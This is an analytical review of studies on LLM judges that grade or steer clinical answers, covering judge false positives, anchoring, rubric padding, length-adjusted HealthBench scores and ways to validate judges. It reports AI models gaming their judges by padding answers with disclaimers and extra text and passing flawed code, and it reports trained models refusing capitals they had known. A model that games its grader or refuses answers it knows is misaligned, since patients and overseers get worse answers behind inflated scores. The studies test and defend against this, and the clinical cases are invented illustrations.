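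A majority vote of five judges of similar ability did not help, because most of them doubted the same answers. The two models trained on that vote refused to give 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Replacing the five with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge that knew the answers, caused no such loss.

A clinical judge that wrongly objects to reduced doses could similarly lead an agent to stop recommending them, and the agent's overall accuracy might hardly change. In Yue and Vance's experiment, neither accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the loss.

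There is still some reason to choose a judge from another model family. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT judge may miss clinical errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by another family often helped more than self-checking. As models got stronger, they became worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other families. In Zhou's training runs, using Llama as the judge reduced the final gap from about 0.61 to 0.40 on a smaller test set. Some of that reduction may reflect Llama's harshness, and a gap of 0.40 is still far too large for a reliable judge.

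### Making the judge answer first

The most effective change in Zhou's experiments kept the same judge model but changed its procedure. When prompted to recompute the problem and reject the answer if uncertain, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, and could accept only a match, it accepted 1.2%. It could see the proposed answer in both cases.

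Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which the proposed answer pulls the judge's reasoning towards itself. The model could solve 93% of these problems when it was not shown a proposed answer, but it had apparently not used that ability in ordinary grading.

If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making exactly the same mistake. This gives a limit that depends on the judge:

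false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy on those problems

For Qwen3-4B, the limit was about 7%. When Zhou hid the proposed answer completely and rewarded the generator during training for matching the judge's solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the method stopped the inflation without making the generator better at maths.

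Part of this benefit may come from longer reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that graded a visible answer could write up to 256 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). The judge that solved the problem independently had reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048.

Zhou found the same weakness in code. Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs for 120 recent coding problems, and hidden tests determined which ones worked. About 30% were correct. When the same model judged the programs, it accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. Requiring approval from Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B as well reduced this to 16.4%, which is lower than any of the three achieved alone but still 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent.

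The inflation also appeared when Zhou selected among finished programs without any training. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the judge picked its preferred program from 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 38 points to 23, but increased it for Qwen3-1.7B from 59 to 64, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

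Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found this limit in much stronger models, using a set-up closer to a refinement loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds, and each new round started from the two best programs of the previous one. Half the score came from tests visible to the search and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A typical program merged 1–2 with 3–4, although those intervals do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible and cited it as a reason for full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, these failures fell to zero in both runs.

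On the other task where the method made a difference, reading durations written as text, having the judge answer first raised the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted badly formed durations, so programs with the same fault matched it. In one run, the final programs got the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's faulty solution.

Gozel recommends first checking whether the judge can do the task itself. Opus 4.8 failed the duration task in all three attempts, which is consistent with its failure as a judge on that task. But it solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so its two perfect runs there were probably partly luck. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs misled it, even with ordinary grading. This was a single run on a small task, but it shows that the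 model that is more capable overall is not always the better judge of a particular problem.

Gozel, who is founding a company to assess automated evaluators, also inspected 24 default judge configurations in widely used evaluation software. None required the judge to answer the question itself first. Nine asked it to work through the problem with the proposed answer in view, the approach that failed in Zhou's experiment. A clinical team that copies a standard template is therefore unlikely to get the protection of a judge that answers first.

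For the apixaban case, the judge would receive the patient's details, write down a dose, and then compare it with the draft. If it knows the dose-reduction rule, it would write 2.5 mg and reject a draft that says 5 mg, but otherwise it would write 5 mg, reject a correct draft, and steer the loop towards the wrong dose. Before using this method, a team should measure the judge's accuracy on cases with known doses.

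Whole clinical documents are harder to judge, because there are many good ways to write a discharge summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested giving a judge a reference answer. On 500 pairs of items, this raised balanced accuracy, which gives right and wrong items equal weight, from 64.5% to 91.9%. On 310 summaries, however, the reference tended to make the judge flag correct sentences as errors, though this result was statistically significant with only one of two scoring methods.

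A summary the judge wrote itself would probably cause the same problem and could also contain mistakes. Having the judge answer first therefore works better for individual decisions within a document, such as the drug, the dose or the date of the next blood test.

### Why the studies differ on stronger judges

Mahmoud et al. and Zhou agree that training against a weak judge can raise the score much faster than true quality, and that the judges' errors are not specific to one model. In the medical study, the weak and strong judges failed in the same ways. The wrong answers that fooled Qwen also fooled Llama and Gemma.

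Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a stronger judge. The medical training used GPT-OSS-120B as its judge throughout. Zhou's largest judge had 14 billion parameters, and no model in that study was trained against a frontier judge, so the results cannot show that a much stronger judge would fail. Gozel's experiment shows that a frontier judge can praise an obvious fault, but it covered only a few small coding tasks.

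The judges' tasks also differed. Most criteria in the medical rubrics depend on whether the answer contains something specific, so a careful reader can usually mark them correctly. Judging a maths answer requires solving the problem, and Zhou's judges mostly failed to do that when they could see the proposed answer. Clinical rubrics can contain both kinds of criterion. A judge can mark "Recommends 2.5 mg twice daily" by reading carefully, but to mark "Recommends a suitable dose" it has to work out the dose, and a stronger model will help only if it does so.

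The two studies also measured truth differently. The maths study used known answers, which expose a mistake even when every judge makes it. The medical study counted an error only when all three models on its panel noticed it, so it missed any error that one of them overlooked. The finding that GPT-OSS-120B was a better training judge than GPT-4o-mini is credible, especially given the HealthBench results, but how many errors remained under the strong judge is uncertain.

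Both studies also began with models that performed poorly. Zhou's model answered about one problem in five correctly, and the panel awarded the medical model about a quarter of the rubric's weight. A current clinical agent would do much better on routine questions, which limits how large the gap between the judge's scores and true performance could become. On difficult cases, the agent could be just as vulnerable to over-optimisation, and a judge of similar ability would be least likely to know the right answer in those cases.

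## Whether meeting a clinical rubric makes an answer better

Even a judge that never misread a criterion would grade only what the rubric lists, so the strong-judge view also depends on the assumption that meeting more of the rubric makes an answer better. Two studies from 2026 tested this assumption by training small models on medical rubrics. In both, the trained models met more criteria, but their answers got worse by other measures.

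Mahmoud and colleagues had their held-out panel of three frontier models compare a model's answers to 500 medical prompts before and after they trained it with their strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it.

In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

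| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric-free graders are also models, and no clinician compared the answers. The graders' instructions probably biased the result too. The researchers told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but a doctor who cared more about completeness might have chosen differently.

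*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a more concrete standard. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored the model on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. One set was specific to each conversation, like the training rubrics. The other contained consensus criteria that clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. These measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

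The score on the first set of criteria, which the study calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the second, called appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both sets, so a difference between graders cannot explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

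The training judge was imperfect. A grader from the same family found a smaller loss of appropriateness, so the training judge's leniency may account for some of the damage. Stopping early would not have helped much, because when the researchers repeated the training, most of the loss came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

### Why extra text earns points

Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 12,956 criteria from their medical rubrics by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the absence of something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule, carried 8.6%.

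When a criterion checks whether an answer includes something, a generator can usually meet it by adding a sentence. The added sentence lowers the score only if another criterion penalises it, and few do. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer could mislead someone.

The trained model's behaviour fits this explanation. Over training, the share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are about the easiest thing to add, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

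Longer answers also contained more mistakes. For any given prompt, the versions that met more presence-based criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims. The share of claims that were incorrect did not rise, so the model was apparently saying more at about the same reliability. This is still a problem in clinical use, because one wrong instruction among forty correct ones can harm a patient. These findings are correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria.

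*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive more directly, before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| Name an extra item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 |

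Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the last two changes are too small to distinguish from noise. An answer that dropped its key recommendation but named one extra item could score more than six points higher.

Both studies trained a model, but repeatedly revising a single answer probably creates the same incentive, because the simplest way to meet a missed criterion is to add a sentence.

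### How HealthBench scores an answer, and why length now counts

Much of the research on clinical judges takes its criteria or scores from HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 doctors from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* adds that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to expose models' mistakes, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

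A model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then:

score = (positive points earned − negative points incurred) / all available positive points

Negative criteria describe faults, such as recommending the wrong drug, and an answer loses points if it contains one. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated that absence-based criteria make up 22.5% of HealthBench's weight, compared with 8.6% in their training rubrics.

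When they tested their trained model on HealthBench's questions, its rubric-free overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on their own prompts. A likely reason is that the answers to HealthBench's questions grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The authors regard the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but that cannot explain this difference, because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used to train the model or guide the rubric-free graders.

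Even a balanced rubric tends to favour long answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. OpenAI's later scoring corrects for this. HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases built on clinicians' own queries, reports a length-adjusted score. *MDIA*, citing an appendix to OpenAI's paper, gives the penalty as 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ per character beyond 2,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 100, that is 1.47 points for every 500 characters:

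adjusted score = raw score − 0.00294 × (characters − 2,000)

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean technology company NAVER, uses the same rate. KMed-31B is a medical model small enough for hospitals to run on their own hardware. Without its optional reasoning mode, it scores 50.20 on HealthBench Professional before adjustment and 43.10 after. The formula implies that its answers average about 4,400 characters.

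The length adjustment raises the scores of short answers. LLM Reference, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard, a subset of the most difficult conversations. The model's answers averaged 1,751 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 31.1 to 33.1. If the adjustment there also starts from 2,000 characters, the rate must be about 4 points per 500 characters, much steeper than on HealthBench Professional.

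The adjustment can reverse a conclusion about how to train a model. The KMed team trained one version of its consultation model with a judge that scored every criterion separately and added up the results. For another version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score:

| Benchmark | Judge's method in training | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Criteria scored separately | 56.19 | 3.82 |
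| HealthBench Hard | One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | Criteria scored separately | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| HealthBench Professional | One overall score | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Separate scoring gets higher raw scores on both benchmarks, but after adjustment its scores are lower on both, and its HealthBench Hard score falls almost to zero. Its answers had grown to about twice the length of the other version's. GPT-5-mini graded all the answers, so the scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

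Developers can also tune an agent to avoid a length penalty. *MDIA* shortened its clinical agent's answers at run time, without training, by telling the agent to stay under 3,000 characters and having a verifier trim each answer before release. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score with GPT-5.4 as grader rose from 61.66 to 62.72.

At OpenAI's rate, cutting 1,594 characters should by itself add about 4.7 points. The score rose by only 1.06, so the trimmed answers probably lost about 3.6 points on the rubric criteria. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, the score fell from 67.71 to 65.85 (a footnote gives the two figures in the opposite order). Whether the shorter answers were better for clinicians depends on what the agent cut, which neither score can show.

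### A discharge summary scored four ways

Suppose the 82-year-old goes home from hospital on the correct dose of apixaban. The hospital has stopped her aspirin, because taking both drugs raises the risk of bleeding, and her family doctor needs to repeat a kidney test within a week. An agent writes the discharge summary, and a judge applies this invented rubric without error:

| Criterion | Points | Short version | Padded version |
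|---|---|---|---|
| States the main diagnosis | 2 | Met | Met |
| Lists discharge medicines with doses | 3 | Met | Met |
| States what follow-up she needs | 2 | Met | Met |
| Describes the hospital stay | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Lists warning signs | 1 | Not met | Met |
| Gives lifestyle advice | 1 | Not met | Met |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **10** |

The short summary has 1,800 characters. The critique correctly lists three unmet criteria, so the agent expands the summary to 6,000. The added warning signs improve the summary. But the agent also pastes in the list of medicines the patient took before admission, which makes aspirin look like a current prescription. The request for a kidney test ends up on the last page.

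The rubric writer could now add two negative criteria: −4 for listing a stopped medicine as current, and −2 for burying something the family doctor has to do. The writer could also apply the length adjustment from HealthBench Professional. Out of 100, the two versions would then score:

| Scoring rule | Short version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria only | 70.0 | 100.0 |
| With the length adjustment | 70.6 | 88.2 |
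| With the negative criteria | 70.0 | 40.0 |
| With both | 70.6 | 28.2 |

The worse, padded summary stays well ahead after the length adjustment. It would have to be about 10,200 characters longer than the short one to lose a 30-point lead through length alone. The negative criteria reverse the order, but only because the rubric's writer anticipated these two faults. If the agent had invented a penicillin allergy instead, neither criterion would apply and the padded summary would keep its 100 points before any length adjustment.

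### Whether better rubrics solve the problem

Rubric designers can reasonably reply that a rubric written for an individual case can name the mistakes that matter for that patient, as a clinician could have done with the aspirin. Negative criteria can penalise those mistakes, and developers can keep updating the criteria as the agent finds new ways to score. Clinicians wrote rubrics this specific for Shah and colleagues' 823 encounters, although nobody optimised an agent against them.

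The *KMed-31B Technical Report* partly tests all three ideas, again in training. Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with negative weights for errors a reply might make. When the judge scored these criteria separately, the answers still grew much longer. By the end, the model met 89.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 72.9% under a single overall score. Case-specific and negative criteria therefore did not prevent padding by themselves. The KMed team suggests that an overall score stops rising once further additions no longer change the judge's impression, whereas separate scoring still rewards the model for each remaining criterion it meets.

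In a later stage, the team regenerated each rubric during training, using reference answers from several models and the trained model's latest attempts. Scores rose by a further 3.07 points on HealthBench Hard and 1.54 on HealthBench Professional. These gains are mildly encouraging for updating rubrics during training, but the scores are not adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for part of the improvement.

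*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the addition of points more than the criteria themselves. In a weighted sum, lifestyle advice can make up for a missed emergency. Its remedy, called ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision, such as ruling out an emergency, ordering tests and deciding where the patient should go. Each group also has a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's points:

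group's points = full weight if every criterion holds and the failure clause does not apply, otherwise 0

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also scores criteria jointly. It contrasts this with HealthBench, where doing well on one criterion can make up for doing poorly on another.

The researchers compared several rewards on Qwen3-4B:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
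|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria scored separately and added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the maximum length made the answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. Padding may therefore be mostly a symptom of the problem, and a length limit does not restore a missing decision. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Asking for one overall score did slightly better, as it had for KMed.

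The evidence for negative criteria is weaker. Removing the failure clauses lowered ProRubric's appropriateness score by 2.3 points, less than the score varied between training runs. The clauses did change the incentive before training. Recommending a needless high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points under ProRubric but did not lower it under the ordinary sum.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out, and these results do not refute that explanation. None of the rewards restored most of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria could explain some of the remaining loss, as could judge error and the way ProRubric still adds points across groups. In the discharge summary, a failure clause about stopped medicines would remove the padded version's 3 medicine points. Its lifestyle advice and other content would still earn points, so it would score 7 out of 10,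 the same as the short version.

The original model scored higher on appropriateness, but it was not clearly better, because its conservative answers missed most of the case-specific requirements. The best result came from training the model to imitate the example answers supplied with the same dataset, without using the rubric as a reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and HealthBench coverage also improved, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

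## Whether agreement with physicians shows that a judge can steer a loop

The best evidence for the strong-judge view is that some judges agree closely with physicians. The Mayo Clinic's judge agreed with them in 93.1% of exchanges, but it graded answers that nobody had revised to raise their scores. A refinement loop produces different outputs and tends to end with ones its judge scores well.

This happens even if the generator ignores the critique. The Mayo Clinic's judge accepted 9.8% of wrong answers. Suppose an agent's first draft contains a mistake, three revisions fail to correct it, and the loop stops as soon as the judge accepts a draft. If the judge has an independent 9.8% chance of accepting each of the four drafts, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

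1 − (1 − 0.098)⁴ ≈ 0.34

About a third of these uncorrected mistakes would eventually be accepted, even though the judge still rejects nine in ten wrong drafts. The true share could be lower, because a judge that catches a mistake once will often catch it again. It could also be higher, because a real generator revises each draft to answer the judge's objections.

### Four patients, two drafts each

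Agreement also depends on which outputs a study compares. In this invented example, a physician and a judge each score two drafts for four patients, out of 10:

| Case | Physician, first draft | Judge, first draft | Physician, last revision | Judge, last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat prescription for a stable patient | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Antibiotic for a bladder infection | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
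| Apixaban for the 82-year-old | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Anticoagulant after a recent bleed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Across all eight drafts, the correlation between the physician's and the judge's scores is 0.90, which most studies would report as excellent. But in all four cases the physician prefers the first draft and the judge prefers the last, so the correlation within each case is −1. A loop that follows this judge therefore makes all four recommendations worse.

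The overall correlation between physician and judge scores is high because the cases differ so much in difficulty. Both give high marks to answers on easy cases, such as a repeat prescription, and low marks to answers on hard ones, such as a patient with a recent bleed. This agreement doesn't show that the judge can pick the better of two drafts for the same patient, which is what the loop uses the score for.

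A team that validated this judge only on first drafts would find a perfect correlation with the physician, because the judge always scores exactly one point lower. The correlation would also be perfect on last revisions alone, where the judge always scores one point higher. An intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences, like the one Croxford and colleagues used for hospital summaries, would be 1 in both cases. The team would find the fault only by comparing the two rounds.

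### Choosing among four answers to one prompt

The pattern was milder in Landesberg's study, which looked at selection among finished, non-clinical answers. The GPT-5 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Each prompt had four ordinary answers. Two came from one Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The reference scores came with the dataset and are themselves only a proxy for quality. Landesberg took the answer with the highest judge score, broke ties at random, and calculated how much of the possible improvement this captured:

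recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation splits accordingly:

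overall r = r between prompts × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r within prompts × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The within-prompt correlation is 0.27, so the second term is only 0.06. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, so a judge that ranked the four answers at random could still have had an overall correlation of 0.41.

Recovery was low partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible gain recovered on 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The judge could often tell which answer was better even though its separate scores had not shown it. But direct comparison did not reliably help when the judge had four answers to choose from. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, comparing every pair recovered 12.3% of the possible gain on 100 prompts,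 while separate scores recovered 26.2%.

Easy comparisons can hide these problems. When Landesberg included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the ordinary answers apart. A clinical team that validates its judge on a mix of good and obviously bad notes could get a similarly inflated result.

A small pilot came closer to the conditions of a loop, because one model wrote all four answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and the stronger GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%. The pilot used only 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure means little. Still, successive drafts of one recommendation are probably at least as similar as four separate answers, so they may be just as hard for a judge to rank. Recalibrating the judge's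 scores without changing their order would not help, because the judge would still pick the same drafts.

### Clinical errors that judges approve

LLM judges in clinical studies make mistakes that an overall agreement figure can hide. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) focused on outputs that clinicians had failed. They took 40 rare diagnostic cases and prepared five versions of each, most with some clues removed. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, diagnosed every version. Two physicians and two senior medical interns then graded seven aspects of each answer, including diagnosis, reasoning and clarity of communication.

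This produced 142 failures, which the clinicians had scored at 0.25 or less out of 1. Four LLM judges graded the same failures with the correct diagnosis in their prompts, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as approval. GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of them, a small DeepSeek model 56.7% and Llama-3.1-8B 88.7%. HuatuoGPT approved every failure for which it returned a valid score.

As a judge, GPT-4o-mini approved 15.5% of wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of incorrect reasoning chains. To check a diagnosis, it only had to compare the name with the correct one in the prompt. The prompt contained no reference answer for the reasoning, so the judge had to follow the argument and find the flaw.

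Automated judges can make mistakes even when comparing the names of diagnoses. One patient had pyloric atresia, a blockage at the outlet of the stomach. HuatuoGPT's reasoning included signs of this, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage further along the gut. The clinicians scored the diagnosis 0, but the automated judges gave it full marks.

The reasoning result is more worrying for a loop because the generator can easily rewrite an explanation. The third revision of the apixaban recommendation added a rationale for the wrong dose. A judge that approves nearly any fluent rationale would reward that addition and would not prompt the generator to revise the dose.

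Current judges would probably approve fewer failures than the judges in *CLExEval* did. Those judges were small or old, two of them had written the answers being judged, and the clinicians chose unusually difficult cases. The study also tested only known failures, so it measured false positives, not agreement with physicians on ordinary outputs.

*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at a German university hospital. It compared six open-weight models with clinical experts on four kinds of German document. When the task was to flag harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors, depending on the model and prompt.

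The configuration that caught the most errors had the lowest agreement with the experts, so a team that chose its judge by agreement would have rejected the one most likely to stop a dangerous letter. Its chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84 for the task. False alarms probably lowered its score. For example, if 5 of 100 passages contain an error, a judge that passes everything agrees with the experts on 95, while one that finds all five errors but wrongly flags 20 other passages agrees on only 80.

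Judges agreed less with experts when choosing between two discharge summaries (0.20 to 0.50) than when scoring report summaries one at a time (0.62 to 0.87). Swapping the order of the two discharge summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of a judge's choices, and the reversals favoured the model-written summary over the human-written one. In a loop, a model writes both drafts, so the preference for model-written text may matter less. But if the loop keeps a revision only when the judge prefers it to the previous draft, the order of presentation could decide which draft is kept.

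The judges' succinctness scores for report summaries also differed from the experts' by more than a point on average, mostly because the judges rated the summaries as more succinct. Such a judge would do little to discourage a loop from padding its summaries.

Pakull and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a judge replaced the expert panel. The preferred summary changed in 41.7% of comparisons, and 10.2% of clinical errors went unnoticed. All of these judges graded fixed texts, so the figures do not include any further loss from optimisation.

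### Verdicts without abstention

Better judges can look about as reliable as a physician. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine LLMs graded five models' answers to 3,800 exam-style questions. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus at a kappa of 0.694, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians.

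The same study found two weaknesses that matter more in a loop than in a one-off evaluation. Four of the five models that had written answers graded their own more favourably than judges from other model families did. Seven of the nine LLMs also rarely abstained, doing so in at most 0.51% of their ratings, and two of the strongest never did. Physicians could decline to grade an answer outside their expertise, and did so more often on questions they found difficult.

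A judge that is unsure could abstain so that the case goes to a doctor. If it always gives a verdict instead, the loop will accept or revise a draft based on a guess.

Asking the judge more directly for its uncertainty may help a little. In a test with 500 of the chat prompts, Landesberg had a better grader make a quarter of the decisions and compared ways of choosing which ones. Picking the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest captured 5% of the possible gain over a random choice, while picking those where the judge gave the widest confidence intervals captured 26%. The intervals were too narrow, as the judge's stated 95% intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, but they still identified some of the decisions that most needed regrading.

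### How often healthcare studies check their judges

Most published work on clinical judges would not reveal these problems. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, examined 49 studies:

| Practice | Studies out of 49 |
|---|---|
| No human experts involved | 13 |
| No test for bias of any kind | 36 |
| Tested whether order affects the verdict | 3 |
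| Tested whether a judge favours its own outputs | 2 |
| Tested whether a judge favours longer outputs | 1 |
| Used only GPT models as judges | 27 |

In the 36 studies that involved people, the median number of expert evaluators was three. Only 12 of the 49 studies used a judge to steer anything, three as a reward in training and nine as part of a multi-agent system. The other 37 used judges only for evaluation, so most of the evidence on judges in this literature comes from work in which no generator was being optimised to satisfy them.

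*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, which covers 134 studies published up to February 2026, is more encouraging. Many of the studies that reported human validation found moderate to strong agreement between the judge and experts, though agreement varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's models were again the most common judges. These agreement results cover only judges that were validated, and researchers may be more likely to publish a validation when its results are good.

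Li and colleagues argue that standard agreement figures cannot distinguish accurate grading from shared ignorance when the judge and the generator have the same gaps in their knowledge. This is right for agreement between two models but less convincing for agreement with physicians, because a physician who knows the apixaban rule would mark a draft recommending 5 mg wrong and expose the judge's mistake. However, the sample may contain too few such cases for the mistake to affect the overall figure.

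### Why agreement still counts

Supporters of LLM judges can fairly reply that a judge must agree with physicians to steer a loop well, even if agreement isn't enough, and Pakull and colleagues say much the same. A judge that cannot recognise a good first draft is unlikely to do so with later revisions. Checking agreement on ordinary outputs also takes little effort, and it can eliminate weak judges before anyone builds a loop around them.

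Landesberg's comparison of five judges, on 500 of the chat prompts, supports this reply:

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Ranking the judges by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, so a team that chose the judge with the highest overall agreement would have chosen correctly. Similarly, in the medical training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge that agreed better with the held-out panel before training also did less damage during it.

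Overall agreement is much less useful for predicting how much a judge will improve the output. GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.56 here and recovered 43.6% of the possible gain. In the 24-prompt pilot, its correlation was higher, but it recovered only 2.2%. The pilot's small size explains some of that difference, and the greater similarity of the pilot's answers might also explain some.

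Physicians also disagree among themselves, so it would be unreasonable to demand more agreement from a judge than they can manage. In one large clinical benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, a panel of LLM judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 and 0.43). But a loop normally has one judge, with the same weaknesses on every case and in every round. Different physicians make different mistakes, and no generator is repeatedly revising its work to suit any one of them.

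### Physician labels on successive drafts

A team can tell whether a judge can steer a loop only if physicians grade several drafts of the same case, including drafts from the last rounds. *AI Consilium* comes fairly close to this for clinical second opinions. In its system, one model plays several specialists, who give separate opinions and then review a combined report for up to five rounds while a moderator revises it. Physicians graded the separate opinions and the final reports for 110 cases, and the developers used some of these grades to tune the judge's instructions.

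The judge alone then scored 190 further cases. On a scale from 0 to 3, it rated the final reports up to 0.65 points higher for factual grounding than the main specialist's initial reasoning. Its average error on that criterion was 0.63 points, measured against physicians' grades that had not been used for tuning.

An error that large does not by itself cancel the gain, because random errors largely average out over 190 cases. A tendency to overrate polished final reports, however, would inflate the gain. Comparing the judge's scores with the physicians' grades for both stages could reveal such a tendency, but the physicians did not grade the rounds in between. Reports that went through more rounds did not score higher, but this proves little because extra rounds happened only when the simulated specialists disagreed.

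A fuller validation would go as follows:

1. The team runs the loop on a sample of real cases with the generator, judge and rubric it plans to use. It lets the loop continue past its usual stopping point and saves every draft.
2. Physicians grade the first draft, at least one from the middle and the last, with the patient's record available. They do not know which round a draft comes from or how the judge scored it.
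3. For each case, the team subtracts the case's average from the physicians' scores and from the judge's scores, then correlates what remains. It also counts ties and how often both sides prefer the same draft.
4. The team calculates the judge's false-positive rate and its average difference from the physicians separately for each round.

In the four-patient example, the third step would give a correlation of −1, and the fourth would show the judge shifting from one point too strict to one point too generous. Landesberg roughly estimates that selecting among four answers becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. Nobody has established an equivalent threshold for repeated revision or for clinical decisions.

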